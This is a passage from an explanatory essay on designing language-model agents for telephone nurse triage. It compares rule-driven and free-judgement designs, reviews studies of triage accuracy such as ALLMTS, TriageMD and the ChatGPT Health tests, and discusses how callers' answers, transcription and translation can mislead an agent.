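Another objection is that the nurse loses information when she stops asking the questions. She interprets while she asks, and notices a pause, breathlessness or a husband prompting in the background. If she receives only a list of answers, she has to judge a patient she has not heard. This seems to me the most serious objection to a strict division of the three jobs, and a good reason to let her speak to the caller whenever the answers are unclear.

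Only some callers can use an agent. Higham and colleagues excluded people who could not hold a conversation in English or who had a significant communication impairment. Among those who answered, 89% finished the call. In Ontario, only 161 of 272 (59%) did, partly because people hung up early. Patients told Meinert and colleagues that they were content with Dora for routine recovery but uneasy about having no human to talk to when something had gone wrong.

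Finally, cataract follow-up is an easier test than a nurse line. The diagnosis is known, the operation went well, the agent has only five symptoms to cover, and few patients have a serious problem. A caller to a nurse line could have any condition, so the agent must first choose the right protocol. The Dora studies support automating closed questions whose answers the patient knows, with doubtful replies going to a clinician. They provide very little evidence on how an agent would handle a frightened man with chest pain who insists it is only indigestion.

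## How an agent works through a protocol

A designer can give a language model one of two jobs in a triage interview. In a free-judgement design, the model picks the disposition itself from the caller's story. In a rule-driven design, the model only identifies the caller's answer to each question, and ordinary software applies the protocol's rule to those answers. A caller might not notice the difference, but the two designs fail in different ways. Only the rule-driven design lets a supervisor trace a disposition to a particular answer.

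### When the model judges urgency itself

An agent that uses free judgement is easy to build. For example, a prompt in *Reason2Decide* (2025) gives the model a telephone triage note and a numbered list of 12 dispositions, and tells it to reply with a single digit and not to ask for more information.

Models that work this way both underestimate and overestimate urgency. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that gives advice on how soon to see a clinician. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on 60 clinician-written cases, each in 16 variations, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. It did well on cases of medium urgency, but it under-triaged 52% of emergencies and over-triaged 65% of non-urgent cases, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a summary for American family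 doctors.

More recent models did better on questions about breathing and lung disease. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk responses, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. The test cases differ too much from those given to ChatGPT Health to show how much of the improvement came from the models. Even at the best of these rates, about one high-risk caller in twelve would get advice that was not urgent enough.

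Making a model more consistent does not solve this. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, Harada (2026) ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, repeatedly on symptom descriptions in Japanese. With one of the two prompts, removing nearly all randomness from the output raised agreement between runs on urgent cases from 0.44 to 0.91. But in every condition, 99.7% to 100% of the recommendations for red-flag cases were less urgent than the minimum Harada had set. The usual advice was self-care for a sudden severe headache, for swollen lips with throat discomfort and for bleeding that would not stop. The recommendations often combined an instruction to act immediately with a mild action.

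Harada prompted the model to behave as a layperson, not a clinician, and the permitted actions included asking family and searching online. The model may have been imitating what ordinary people do, so those percentages are weak evidence of how it would perform if told to triage. The audit is much better evidence that a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

### One call, step by step

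Two systems show in detail how the rule-driven design works, and an agent on a nurse line would need parts of both. ALLMTS, which Janiszewski and colleagues built, applies 314 Schmitt-Thompson protocols for adults to a note that a nurse has already written. It uses GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025. *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes TriageMD, which holds a text conversation with the patient. TriageMD uses GPT-4o-mini, the model Harada audited, and 100 flowcharts from a family medical guide that the American Medical Association published in 2011.

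Suppose a woman rings on Wednesday at 11 a.m. and says, "Dad's been throwing up since Sunday, he can't keep anything down." The agent first establishes the patient's age and sex and the reason for the call. ALLMTS lists every complaint with its onset, starting with the most urgent. It records an age only if the note states one, and otherwise leaves the field empty. A live agent can ask for the missing age, and learns that the father is 71.

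It then looks for protocols that might fit. ALLMTS has too many to show the model at once, so it converts the note and each protocol's title into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are closer together when texts have similar meanings, and keeps the 50 titles nearest to the note. The language model reads short descriptions of these protocols and picks one. The software accepts only titles from the list, so the model cannot select a protocol that doesn't exist. If two protocols fit, the one for a life-threatening condition takes precedence.

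Choosing the protocol is a weak point. TriageMD picked the right chart for 84.66% of opening statements, although the right chart was among the three nearest by embedding 95.29% of the time. When it made a mistake, the search had often found the right chart but the model chose another. For example, when a 12-year-old girl described a strange feeling in her chest and added that it was making her a bit anxious, TriageMD opened the anxiety chart. Vague opening statements lowered accuracy. Liu and colleagues had four language models write the statements, and accuracy ranged from 90.60% on those by GPT-4o to 79.60% on those by Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which tended to be more generic. They suggest showing patients the top three charts. On the telephone, the agent could ask a question that separates the candidates, such as whether the vomiting or the stomach pain came first.

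Once the vomiting protocol is open, the agent puts each question in plain words. The first question in the sample protocol is whether the patient is hard to wake or has fainted. A quick "no" may answer only the second half, so the agent should ask about each separately. The third is whether he has gone 12 hours without passing urine. If his daughter replies "No, nothing since last night", her answer to the question is actually "yes". The agent can avoid this confusion by asking when he last passed urine.

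The agent then classifies the reply. TriageMD's model fills in four fields: whether the reply is on topic, whether it answers the question, whether the answer is yes or no, and whether the speaker sounds uncertain. The software moves on only after a clear yes or no. It repeats the question after an irrelevant reply and asks for confirmation after a doubtful one. Liu and colleagues tested this with 37,200 invented replies from each of four language models. The examples below, for the question "Has he fainted?", are also invented.

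| Type of reply | Example | Handled acceptably | Wrongly moved on or misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | "Nope." | 98.11% | 1.89% |
| Descriptive | "No, he's been sitting up talking to me." | 99.65% | 0.35% |
| Weak | "I don't think so." | 99.69% | 0.31% |
| Uncertain | "I only got here an hour ago." | 99.53% | 0.47% |
| Off topic | "He never drinks enough water." | 98.26% | 1.74% |

Overall, TriageMD handled 99.10% of replies acceptably. That figure counts staying on the same question as a success, even when the model's provisional reading of the reply was wrong. After weak replies such as "I think so", the software moved on correctly only 23% of the time and stayed on the same question about 76% of the time. This is safe, but these callers would usually have to answer again. The test presented one question and one reply at a time, so it does not show how often a whole conversation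 would end in the right disposition.

On the call, the daughter says that her father is awake and has not fainted, which settles the first group. She saw some streaks of blood this morning, so the agent asks how much there was and whether it has happened again. There were two or three thin streaks, once, which the protocol's exception counts as a "no". He last passed urine at nine the previous evening, 14 hours ago, so the first "yes" comes in the third group, and the software assigns "seen today" without using the language model.

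The protocol may also turn out to be the wrong one. Suppose the daughter mentions that her father hit his head on Sunday before the vomiting started. In ALLMTS, some questions link to another protocol. If one of these is the first question answered "yes", the software opens the linked protocol and starts at the top. It allows five switches by default and never returns to a protocol it has already used, which prevents loops. A live agent should carry over the caller's earlier answers, but only to questions that mean the same thing, because similar questions such as "Has he fainted?" and "Did he pass out when he hit his head?" can have different answers.

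### How well ALLMTS performs

In October 2026, Janiszewski and colleagues published a test of ALLMTS on 566 synthetic notes, comparing it with three other ways of using the same model.

| Design | Accuracy | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Model with web search | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Model reads the chosen protocol and decides | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
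| ALLMTS | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

As the third row shows, giving the model the right protocol and letting it choose a disposition produced most of the gain. Answering each question separately under a fixed rule added only 0.05, so being able to check each decision is as important a reason for using the fixed rule as accuracy.

The gap between 0.47 and 0.95 also makes the unaided model look worse at judging urgency than it was, because it had to choose among narrowly different dispositions, such as calling a doctor within 24 hours or seeing one within 24 hours. When it had to choose among only five broad levels of urgency, its accuracy rose to 0.67. It still over-triaged a quarter of the cases, enough to cause trouble for any emergency department that received them.

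The unaided model also tended to repeat its errors. Over ten runs on 50 cases, scored on the five broad levels, it got 12 cases wrong every time. ALLMTS got 47 cases right every time and none wrong every time. Running the unaided model several times and taking the most common answer would therefore have corrected few of its errors.

On the same 50 cases, ALLMTS scored 0.98 on the full list of dispositions, against 0.944 for a panel of five expert triage nurses. The difference is fewer than two cases, which is too small to show that the software is better than the nurses. The nurses' figure comes from the validation of the cases.

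The cases were also tailored to the protocols. The clinical team at Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content, which writes the protocols, wrote the notes from drafts by a language model. They designed each note to test a particular question in a particular protocol and included enough detail to answer it, whereas real notes would often leave out the fact that decides the case. The developers, a software partner of the company that owns the protocols, acknowledge the circularity.

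Results on two outside sets of cases suggest how much this matters. On 43 cases from the first set, accuracy fell to 0.41 and under-triage rose to 0.34. On 37 cases from the second, accuracy fell to 0.58 and under-triage rose to 0.29. More than half the errors in the first set came from ALLMTS finding no positive answer. Clinical experts thought the cases had too little detail to triage without a clarifying question. That is a reasonable defence of a program that can only read notes, but a caller's opening sentence usually gives even less detail.

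ALLMTS also found no positive answer in 9 of its own 566 cases. A Schmitt-Thompson protocol includes questions even for care at home, so a "no" to every question means something has gone wrong, perhaps a misread answer or an unsuitable protocol. The developers counted these nine cases as under-triage, and the cases make up a large part of the 0.04 under-triage rate. A service could remove them by sending every such case to a nurse.

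### Silence is not a "no"

ALLMTS treats anything the note does not mention as a "no", which is called a closed-world assumption. This is tolerable for a finished note, because a nurse has already asked the questions and may have left out some negative answers. It can be dangerous in a live interview, because the caller has mentioned almost nothing at the start of the call.

In her first sentence, the daughter said that her father had been vomiting since Sunday, which is more than 48 hours, but she didn't mention fainting, blood or urine. Under the closed-world assumption, the first three groups are "no" and the fourth is "yes", so the software assigns "seen within a day" after that one sentence. The agent never asks about blood, so it would miss it if her father had been vomiting blood.

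In a live interview, every question should therefore start as unknown, and only something the caller has said can change it. Questions with several parts need a rule for combining the values:

- If the parts are joined by "or", one "yes" makes the whole answer "yes". The answer is "no" only if every part is "no". Otherwise it is unknown.
- If the parts are joined by "and", one "no" makes the whole answer "no". The answer is "yes" only if every part is "yes". Otherwise it is unknown.
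- An exception counts only if the caller confirms it. If the daughter had seen blood but could not say how much, the answer would stay "yes".

If the answer to a question in a more urgent group is unknown, neither software nor a nurse can apply the first-positive rule yet. Meanwhile, the software can work out the range of possible dispositions, from the one for the first "yes" up to the one for the most urgent question whose answer is still unknown, and ask only the questions that could change the result.

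When a caller doesn't know the answer, the agent should usually rephrase the question. If the daughter answers "I'm not sure" to "Was there any blood?", the agent can ask what colour the vomit was, or ask her to check the bowl or put her father on the line. Two Dora patients changed their answers when asked again, which suggests that repeating a question in the same words is a poor choice. If the answer stays unknown, the agent should hand the question to a nurse and mark it as unanswered, so that the nurse does not mistake it for a "no".

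Liu and colleagues suggest giving each question in their flowcharts a third branch for uncertain replies. It could join one of the existing branches, lead to another question or refer the patient to a clinician. This is a good idea because the clinicians who write the protocol would decide in advance where each uncertain reply should lead. An uncertain reply about fainting might send the patient straight to a nurse, while one about the 48 hours could safely count as a "yes". Janiszewski and colleagues are developing an interactive version of ALLMTS with an "unknown" state but have not yet evaluated it.

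### How small errors add up

The 1.89% risk of misreading a reply accumulates over the many questions in an interview. If the chance of misreading one reply is *p*, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one misreading in *n* replies is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is about 17% for ten brief replies (1 − 0.9811¹⁰) and about 44% for thirty. The mildest cases take the most questions, so they have the highest risk of a misreading.

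Longer answers help, because at the 0.35% rate for descriptive replies, the chance over ten questions falls to about 3.4%. An agent could therefore do better by asking "How is he acting at the moment?" and extracting the answer from the reply than by collecting one-word answers, provided it asks about anything the description leaves out.

Errors in choosing the protocol add to errors in interpreting replies. If TriageMD picks the right chart 84.66% of the time and then has to interpret ten brief replies, it has about a 70% chance of completing both stages without a mistake. This estimate is rough because the two kinds of error are probably related, since a caller who describes the problem vaguely at first is likely to keep giving vague answers.

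Most of these mistakes would lead to over-triage, because most of the true answers are "no". Misreading leads to under-triage only when the agent misses a real "yes", and many patients have only one or two. Suppose the true answer is "yes" only for the tenth question. If the agent misreads yes and no equally often, it has about a 16% chance of over-triaging the patient on the first nine questions, and about a 1.6% chance of reaching the tenth and missing the "yes".

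The two errors may not be equally common, though. TriageMD was less accurate on brief replies written by Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and Liu and colleagues noticed that these replies often expressed a "yes" indirectly. Some of the 1.89% may therefore be missed positives, the errors that matter most.

An agent can guard against misreadings by reading back the important answers before it gives a disposition. Asking "So he hasn't fainted, and there were a few streaks of blood, just once. Is that right?" takes about ten seconds. If this caught half the misreadings, the chance of at least one uncorrected misreading over ten questions would fall from 17% to about 9%. Having the same model classify each reply a second time would probably achieve less, because it may well misread the same phrase twice. GPT-5.2 repeated its mistakes when it judged urgency.

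### Choosing the next question

A protocol sets most of the question order, but the agent has to come up with its own clarifying questions when a reply is unclear. A designer could instead let the model choose every question. Researchers have mostly studied this approach in diagnosis, where the aim is to name a disease, so their results only partly apply to triage.

An agent first has to decide when to ask a question. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turned medical exam questions into conversations in which a model began with only the patient's age, sex and main complaint and could ask a simulated patient for more. Letting models ask freely lowered their accuracy by 11.3%, in relative terms, compared with making them answer at once. In most cases they asked nothing, and when they did ask, they often repeated themselves or asked for facts that were not in the record.

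Li and colleagues added a separate confidence check before each turn. The model rated its confidence on a five-point scale and explained the rating, and the software averaged three attempts. If the average was too low, the model asked another question. Accuracy rose by 22.3% compared with letting the model ask freely, but this closed only about half the gap between starting with minimal facts and having the full record. The models were Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now old.

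Removing repeated questions from the conversation and rewriting the rest as a paragraph raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 5.7 percentage points compared with letting it ask questions freely. The model had obtained useful information but used it poorly when it was in dialogue form. An agent that records answers in a table as yes, no or unknown doesn't have to work them out again from a long transcript.

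Newer models still differ widely in when they ask. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra on 50 synthetic cases, showing each case with a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the evidence. The models could make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. They disagreed on what to do in 137 of the 200 situations. Qwen asked for more information in half the cases where it already had all the evidence. The cases have no agreed right action, so the study cannot show which model behaved best. It does show that replacing one model with another could change how often callers reach a nurse, even if the service keeps the same instructions.

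Yang and Wu also tested whether Qwen chose its questions well. For each of 105 requests, they compared the fact it asked for with one picked at random from those still hidden. Qwen made a diagnosis 68% of the time after seeing the fact it chose and 57% after seeing the random one. It was right in 44% and 38% of all cases respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About two thirds of the diagnoses it made were correct either way. The facts Qwen chose seem to have made it more willing to diagnose, without clearly improving its accuracy.

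#### Measuring what a question is worth

A more principled method picks the question that should reduce uncertainty the most. Let *D* be the possible conclusions and *H(D)* the entropy, a measure of how spread out their probabilities are. The expected information gain of a question *q* is

IG(*q*) = *H(D)* − Σ *P(a)* · *H(D | a)*

where the sum runs over the possible answers *a*. In words, it is the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty after hearing the answer. *MedClarify* (2026) builds on this idea. Its model proposes possible diagnoses and candidate questions, and the software picks the question with the highest score. The system adapts the formula to diagnosis and uses the plain version above as a baseline for comparison.

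Ranking questions by information alone would work badly in triage, because it would push questions about rare emergencies to the end of the interview, whereas a protocol puts them first. A question can't yield more information than the uncertainty in its answer. If 1% of callers who report vomiting have fainted, asking about fainting yields at most 0.08 bits, while a question that half of them would answer "yes" can yield up to 1 bit.

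An agent can weight each possible answer by the harm that discovering it could prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that a patient has a 1% chance of having fainted, and discovering this prevents 1,000 units of harm. The patient also has a 50% chance of having vomited for two days, and discovering that prevents 5 units. The question about fainting is then worth 10 units and the question about vomiting 2.5, so the agent asks about fainting first, even though it is less likely. Clinicians already make this kind of judgement when they order the questions in a written protocol.

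Choosing questions by information gain has another weakness, even in diagnosis. The most informative question at one step may not belong to the best sequence of questions. *ProbMedTOD* (2026) compared this method with a language model that chose each question after seeing the conversation and the estimated probability of each disease. Choosing by information gain led to worse final diagnoses in six of eight comparisons and tied in one.

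*ALFA* (2025) trains models to ask better clinical questions by rewarding questions that, for example, are clear and that a patient could answer. On a nurse line, this training would be most useful for rewording a protocol question that a caller has not understood.

### What an agent gains and loses by leaving the script

The best argument for letting the model ask its own questions is that a script covers only what its writers foresaw. ALLMTS did badly on the outside cases partly because it could not ask for missing details. A flexible agent can also follow up on something odd, such as a father starting a new diabetes medicine on Saturday, even if the vomiting protocol doesn't mention it.

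The main drawback of giving each caller a different interview is that the agent is no longer guaranteed to ask about every red flag. A supervisor can check a scripted interview by counting how many of the required questions the interviewer asked, as Derkx and colleagues did with Dutch call centres. When interviews differ, she has to judge in each case whether an unasked question would have mattered.

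A model that draws out a good history may still assign the wrong urgency. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) tested the two skills separately with simulated emergency department patients. In one test, models questioned the same simulated patient, and a separate program judged the urgency from what they had found out. In another, every model judged the same finished conversation. The models' performance on the two tasks did not consistently match, which favours separating the questioning from the judgement of urgency.

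A sensible compromise is to let the model add questions but never remove them. It may reword questions, reorder them within a group and follow up on anything unexpected. The software keeps the list of required questions and does not end the interview until each one has been answered or passed to a nurse. Extra information can make the disposition more urgent or bring in a nurse, but it cannot cancel a "yes". A nurse would then hear about the father's new medicine even though no rule mentions it, and the agent would still have to ask about the blood.

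## How callers' answers mislead an agent

An agent can ask every required question, classify each reply correctly and still produce a false record. Suppose the daughter on the vomiting call was asleep when her father collapsed in the bathroom, so she says he has not fainted. The agent records a clear "no" and moves on, and nothing in the conversation suggests that the answer is wrong.

Many tests of medical language models skip this problem because they give the model a finished case, in which someone has already worked out which facts matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between such a case and a patient's own account the preformulation gap. A model's score on finished cases reveals little about how well it would get those facts from a caller.

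### What people leave out

A randomised trial gives some idea of how large the gap can be. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to treat written medical scenarios as their own. Three doctors had agreed on the right disposition for each of the ten scenarios, on a five-level scale from self-care to an ambulance, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

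The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the NHS website. Everyone then chose a disposition and named the conditions behind the choice.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
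| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, at some point in a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant, in the final answer | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% |

Information was lost in both directions. Accuracy fell by roughly 26 percentage points between the scenario and the model's suggestions, mostly because participants told the model too little or it misinterpreted what they said. It fell by at least another 34 points between the model's suggestions and the participants' answers. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants who used a model.

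Dispositions matter more for triage, and the gap in accuracy was much smaller for them. The models alone chose the right disposition in 56.3% of cases, while participants using the models did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. The gap was smaller because the models alone were not very good at triage.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, the participant's first message left out necessary information. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model, and the other nine never did. They all had the facts on a page in front of them, and none was in pain or embarrassed, so they probably left things out because they didn't know what mattered. Bean told NPR that doctors learn to ask about symptoms that a patient would not think to mention (Riddle, 2026, *ChatGPT might give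 you bad medical advice, studies warn*).

One scenario described bleeding around the brain, which typically causes a sudden, extremely severe headache. Two participants sent similar messages, but only one said the headache was the worst they had ever had. The model told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

A protocol would have asked both of them how suddenly the headache began and how bad it was. The trial therefore supports letting the agent lead the interview, because people who describe their symptoms unprompted omit the detail that decides the case. It is weaker evidence about how often a protocol agent would fail, because the participants were acting, the models date from 2024, and nobody had to answer a fixed list of questions.

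*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* reports a randomised trial in which people judged a case before and after using either ChatGPT or Ada, an app that questions users about their symptoms. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada and stayed at about 54% with ChatGPT. The improvement came from recognising cases that needed only self-care, and neither tool produced a statistically significant improvement in spotting emergencies. When people were wrong at first and Ada gave them the right advice, they switched to the right answer in only 63 of 170 cases (37%). An agent should therefore ask what the caller intends to do next, even when its advice is right.

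The protocol approach still depends on the caller's opening words. Some of Bean's participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could reply. If a caller starts with a theory about the cause, the agent should ask for the symptoms behind it before choosing a protocol.

The agent also has to notice information that callers give out of turn. In *A conversation analytical study of call openings in Emergency Medical Service calls*, call-takers began with rapid yes-or-no questions meant to identify critically ill patients. In half the calls, the caller gave the reason for ringing partway through these questions, which caused delay and confusion. An agent that accepts only answers to its current question would discard "he's gone grey" if it had just asked for the address. An agent would do better to check everything the caller says against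 the red flags, whichever question it has just asked.

Patients interviewed for *Exploring two-step and one-step urgent care telephone triage* said that scripted yes-or-no questions on NHS 111 left them feeling unable to ask anything. An open question near the end, such as "Is there anything I haven't asked about?", gives callers a chance to speak up. The patients were describing how they felt, so their accounts don't show that the extra question catches more illness, but it takes only a few seconds.

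### When callers play symptoms down

Participants in every group of the Bean trial, including the control group, tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was. Real callers have more reasons to do so, since they may dread a night in the emergency department, feel that they are wasting a nurse's time, or have someone in the room telling them not to fuss.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* measured how other people's opinions affected OpenAI's consumer health service. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with symptoms and history only and one that added findings such as blood tests. They then made 16 variations of each of these 60 vignettes, changing the patient's race and sex, any obstacle to getting care, and whether the patient quoted someone's opinion, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious. Each of the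 960 responses placed the patient on a four-level scale from staying at home to going to the emergency department.

Quoted opinions had a significant effect only in borderline cases, where the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses with an opinion and in 8 of 240 without one. The published odds ratio is 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), from a statistical model that allows for differences between vignettes. The raw counts give a ratio of about 4.5. The published ratio includes shifts in both directions, since some of the quoted opinions were false alarms. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 that followed an opinion stayed within the levels the doctors accepted.

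ChatGPT Health was giving open-ended advice on a written case, with no protocol to follow and a prompt that did not let it ask questions. A rule-driven agent is less exposed to a friend's opinion because its protocol never has it ask for one, but the opinion can still change the caller's own answers. A man whose wife has told him the pain is wind may describe crushing chest pain as "a bit of tightness". The agent should record the wife's view separately and ask about something observable, such as whether he had to stop walking when the pain came on.

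#### Asking about a red flag in two ways

A caller who has played down a symptom may report it when the agent asks again in different words. The agent might ask about chest pain first and later about any pressure, heaviness or tightness between the jaw and the stomach. How much this helps depends on how many callers who wrongly deny the first would report the second.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 callers have a red flag and that 10% of them deny it when first asked. One question would then miss one caller. Asking a second question about the same red flag would reduce the average number missed to 0.1 if the two answers were independent, but only to 0.5 if half of those who denied it once denied it again. If 2% of the 990 unaffected callers wrongly said "yes" to each question, adding the second question would also raise the number with at least one false "yes" from about 20 to about 39, again assuming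 independent answers.

Asking about a symptom twice adds a lot of work, and doing it for every symptom would make the interview unbearable. It makes sense for a few red flags that callers often play down and where missing a "yes" could be fatal. The second question has to be worded differently, or the caller may repeat the first answer.

### How much weight the ChatGPT Health result can bear

ChatGPT Health's widely reported 52% under-triage rate comes from 33 errors in only 64 responses. Those responses covered four vignettes and two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health missed no emergencies in a separate set of 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta.

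An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study did not reflect how people usually discuss health with ChatGPT and gave a misleading picture of ChatGPT's performance. The company also said that people are supposed to ask follow-up questions and give more context instead of relying on a single response (Advisory Board, 2026).

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested this objection on six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used the 60 original vignettes without the added opinions or obstacles and changed how the models received and answered them. On the four emergency vignettes, the models under-triaged in 17% of responses with the original prompt. The rate was 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely,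 and 21% when the models had to answer the same rewritten message with a single letter.

All the free-text errors were recommendations that the scorers rated as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". In the ketoacidosis case without test results, for example, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. The scorers were two language models instructed to ignore such conditions and judge only the main recommendation. The 24–48 hour rating seems to describe this advice poorly, which makes the 52% hard to use as an estimate of how often real patients would come to harm.

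Fraile Navarro and colleagues had no access to ChatGPT Health, so their retest does not rule out a fault in it either. The asthma vignette without measurements also remained difficult. The six models sent the patient to the emergency department in 4 of 12 responses with the original prompt and in none of 12 in free text. A physician who checked the answers doubted that the emergency department was the only defensible choice for someone who could still speak in full sentences. Still, the vignette without measurements is the version closest to a telephone call, since few callers can report their blood gases.

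An earlier version of the paper claimed that ordinary conversation would fix the problem, but the retest did not support this, and the researchers no longer make the claim in general form. About 37% of the free-text answers asked the patient a direct question, but the test ended before the patient could reply. The researchers call for a test with patient replies scripted in advance, so that the model can ask for what it needs. This would also be a much better test of an agent for a nurse line.

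In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026), OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 Instant was better at recognising when someone may need urgent care and at asking for relevant context. This is OpenAI's own claim, and it is not based on a repeat of the Ramaswamy test.

#### Crisis messages

The criticisms about scoring apply less to the test's findings about suicide, because Ramaswamy and colleagues recorded whether ChatGPT Health displayed a banner linking to a crisis line and didn't have to interpret its advice. The banner appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. For a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal blood test results.

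Blood tests have no bearing on whether a caller needs a crisis line. A caller could easily mention suicidal thoughts among similar reassurances ("the doctor says I'm healthy, I'm sleeping fine"), so an agent should check the answer about suicide separately from the rest of the account. Asking a model how sure it is would add little protection. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of the available ratings, including those for all 23 emergencies they under-triaged.

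### Misunderstood words and second-hand answers

Callers' descriptions of their symptoms reflect what they think is wrong. In *Correction*, an addition to their review of communication in telephone triage, Fotland, Midtbø and colleagues (2026) report that callers' knowledge and past experience affect how they describe symptoms. A woman with a history of migraine may therefore say "it's one of my migraines" about a headache quite unlike her previous ones.

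Unusual descriptions of symptoms can mislead people as well as software. In *Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description*, Gamst-Jensen, Lippert and Egerod (2017) studied under-triaged calls to an out-of-hours service in the Copenhagen region and linked the errors to atypical descriptions and to how the two people on the call communicated. An agent that finds a protocol by matching words may be especially prone to such errors, because a patient who says his chest "feels like a wet towel" has used none of the expected terms.

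Plain wording helps with some of this. "Has he passed water?" can confuse a caller who would understand "Has he had a wee?", and "Is he harder to wake than usual?" is better than "Is he lethargic?" Asking one thing at a time also helps, but even a single question can cause trouble if it offers a choice. *‘Primary care sensitive’ situations that result in an ambulance attendance*, a study of recorded British emergency calls, found that questions offering alternatives were particularly awkward for some callers and that call-takers got round this by slightly changing the script. An agent that asks whether the pain is constant or comes and goes should accept "it was constant until an hour ago" without forcing a choice. The researchers observed where conversations went wrong but did not measure whether different wording produced better dispositions.

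In the same recordings, most callers were ringing on behalf of someone else. When asked something they didn't know, some gave answers that kept the call sounding urgent. Second-hand answers can make a disposition too urgent or not urgent enough. A mother who cannot tell whether her son's breathing is abnormal may say that it is, for fear of being refused an ambulance, while a neighbour who has not looked properly may say that it's fine.

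The agent can reduce both errors by asking how the caller knows. It can ask "Can you see him now?" to tell an observation from a guess, and "Can he come to the phone?" because the patient may be able to answer for himself. If the patient cannot talk, the agent should give the nurse both the answer and who supplied it. If the agent reports "No fainting, according to a daughter who arrived an hour ago", the nurse knows that the patient could have fainted before the daughter arrived.

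Callers sometimes change their answers during the call. The patient may have remembered something, the symptom may have got worse, or the caller may have realised that a "yes" leads to hospital. One of Bean's participants deliberately withheld information to see whether the model would get the answer right without it. The agent cannot reliably tell these reasons apart using only the caller's words. It should record both answers with their times, ask one neutral question about the difference, and use the more urgent answer until a nurse resolves the discrepancy.

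### Errors in the transcript

On a voice call, software usually converts speech into text before a language model interprets it. Speech recognition favours likely sequences of words, and it tends to make more mistakes with accents that are rare in its training recordings. A television in the background or a poor line adds to the errors. Older callers may speak quietly or pause so long that the software treats their answer as finished.

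Breathlessness is the most worrying case because the symptom can make the transcript less reliable just when the answer matters most. Suppose the agent asks a man whether he can lie flat, and he says "I can't", then stops for air before adding "not without choking". If the software misses the faint "t", it records "I can". If it treats the pause as the end of his turn, the agent may talk over the rest of his answer.

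Reading the answer back ("You can't lie flat. Is that right?") can catch both this kind of error and a misread reply. Because "fifteen" and "fifty" sound alike on a poor line, the agent should say the digits of a number separately or let the caller enter them on the keypad. But the daughter who slept through her father's faint would confirm her false "no" if the agent read it back. Callers can also easily agree to a long list of negatives without listening, so the agent should read back only a few answers at a time.

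An agent should limit how often it repeats a question, because a caller may withdraw a true answer when asked again, as two Dora patients seem to have done. For a red-flag question, one reworded attempt seems enough before a nurse takes over, but the agent can reasonably ask several times about a misheard postcode. Two patients are too few to establish where the limit should be, though.

#### Speaking through a second language

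A caller who speaks some English may understand "pain" and "blood" but not "numb", and may say "yes" out of politeness. Negative questions are especially risky because in Japanese and several other languages, "yes" in reply to "You haven't fainted?" can mean "That's right, I haven't." A short positive question ("Did you faint?") avoids this ambiguity. Asking the caller to describe what happened checks understanding better than another yes-or-no question.

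Translation can also change a caller's meaning. A son interpreting for his mother may soften or leave out what embarrasses him. Translation software can produce a fluent sentence with a wrong word in it, so neither the caller nor a nurse reading the transcript would notice the error. The agent should keep the original words alongside the translation, and offer a nurse with a professional interpreter when the caller struggles to answer a red-flag question.

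The two large studies above give little guidance on languages other than English. Bean and colleagues required participants to speak English, and Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* lists ChatGPT Health's use in other languages as a topic for future research. A service therefore needs to test its agent in each language it offers.

### What a nurse hears

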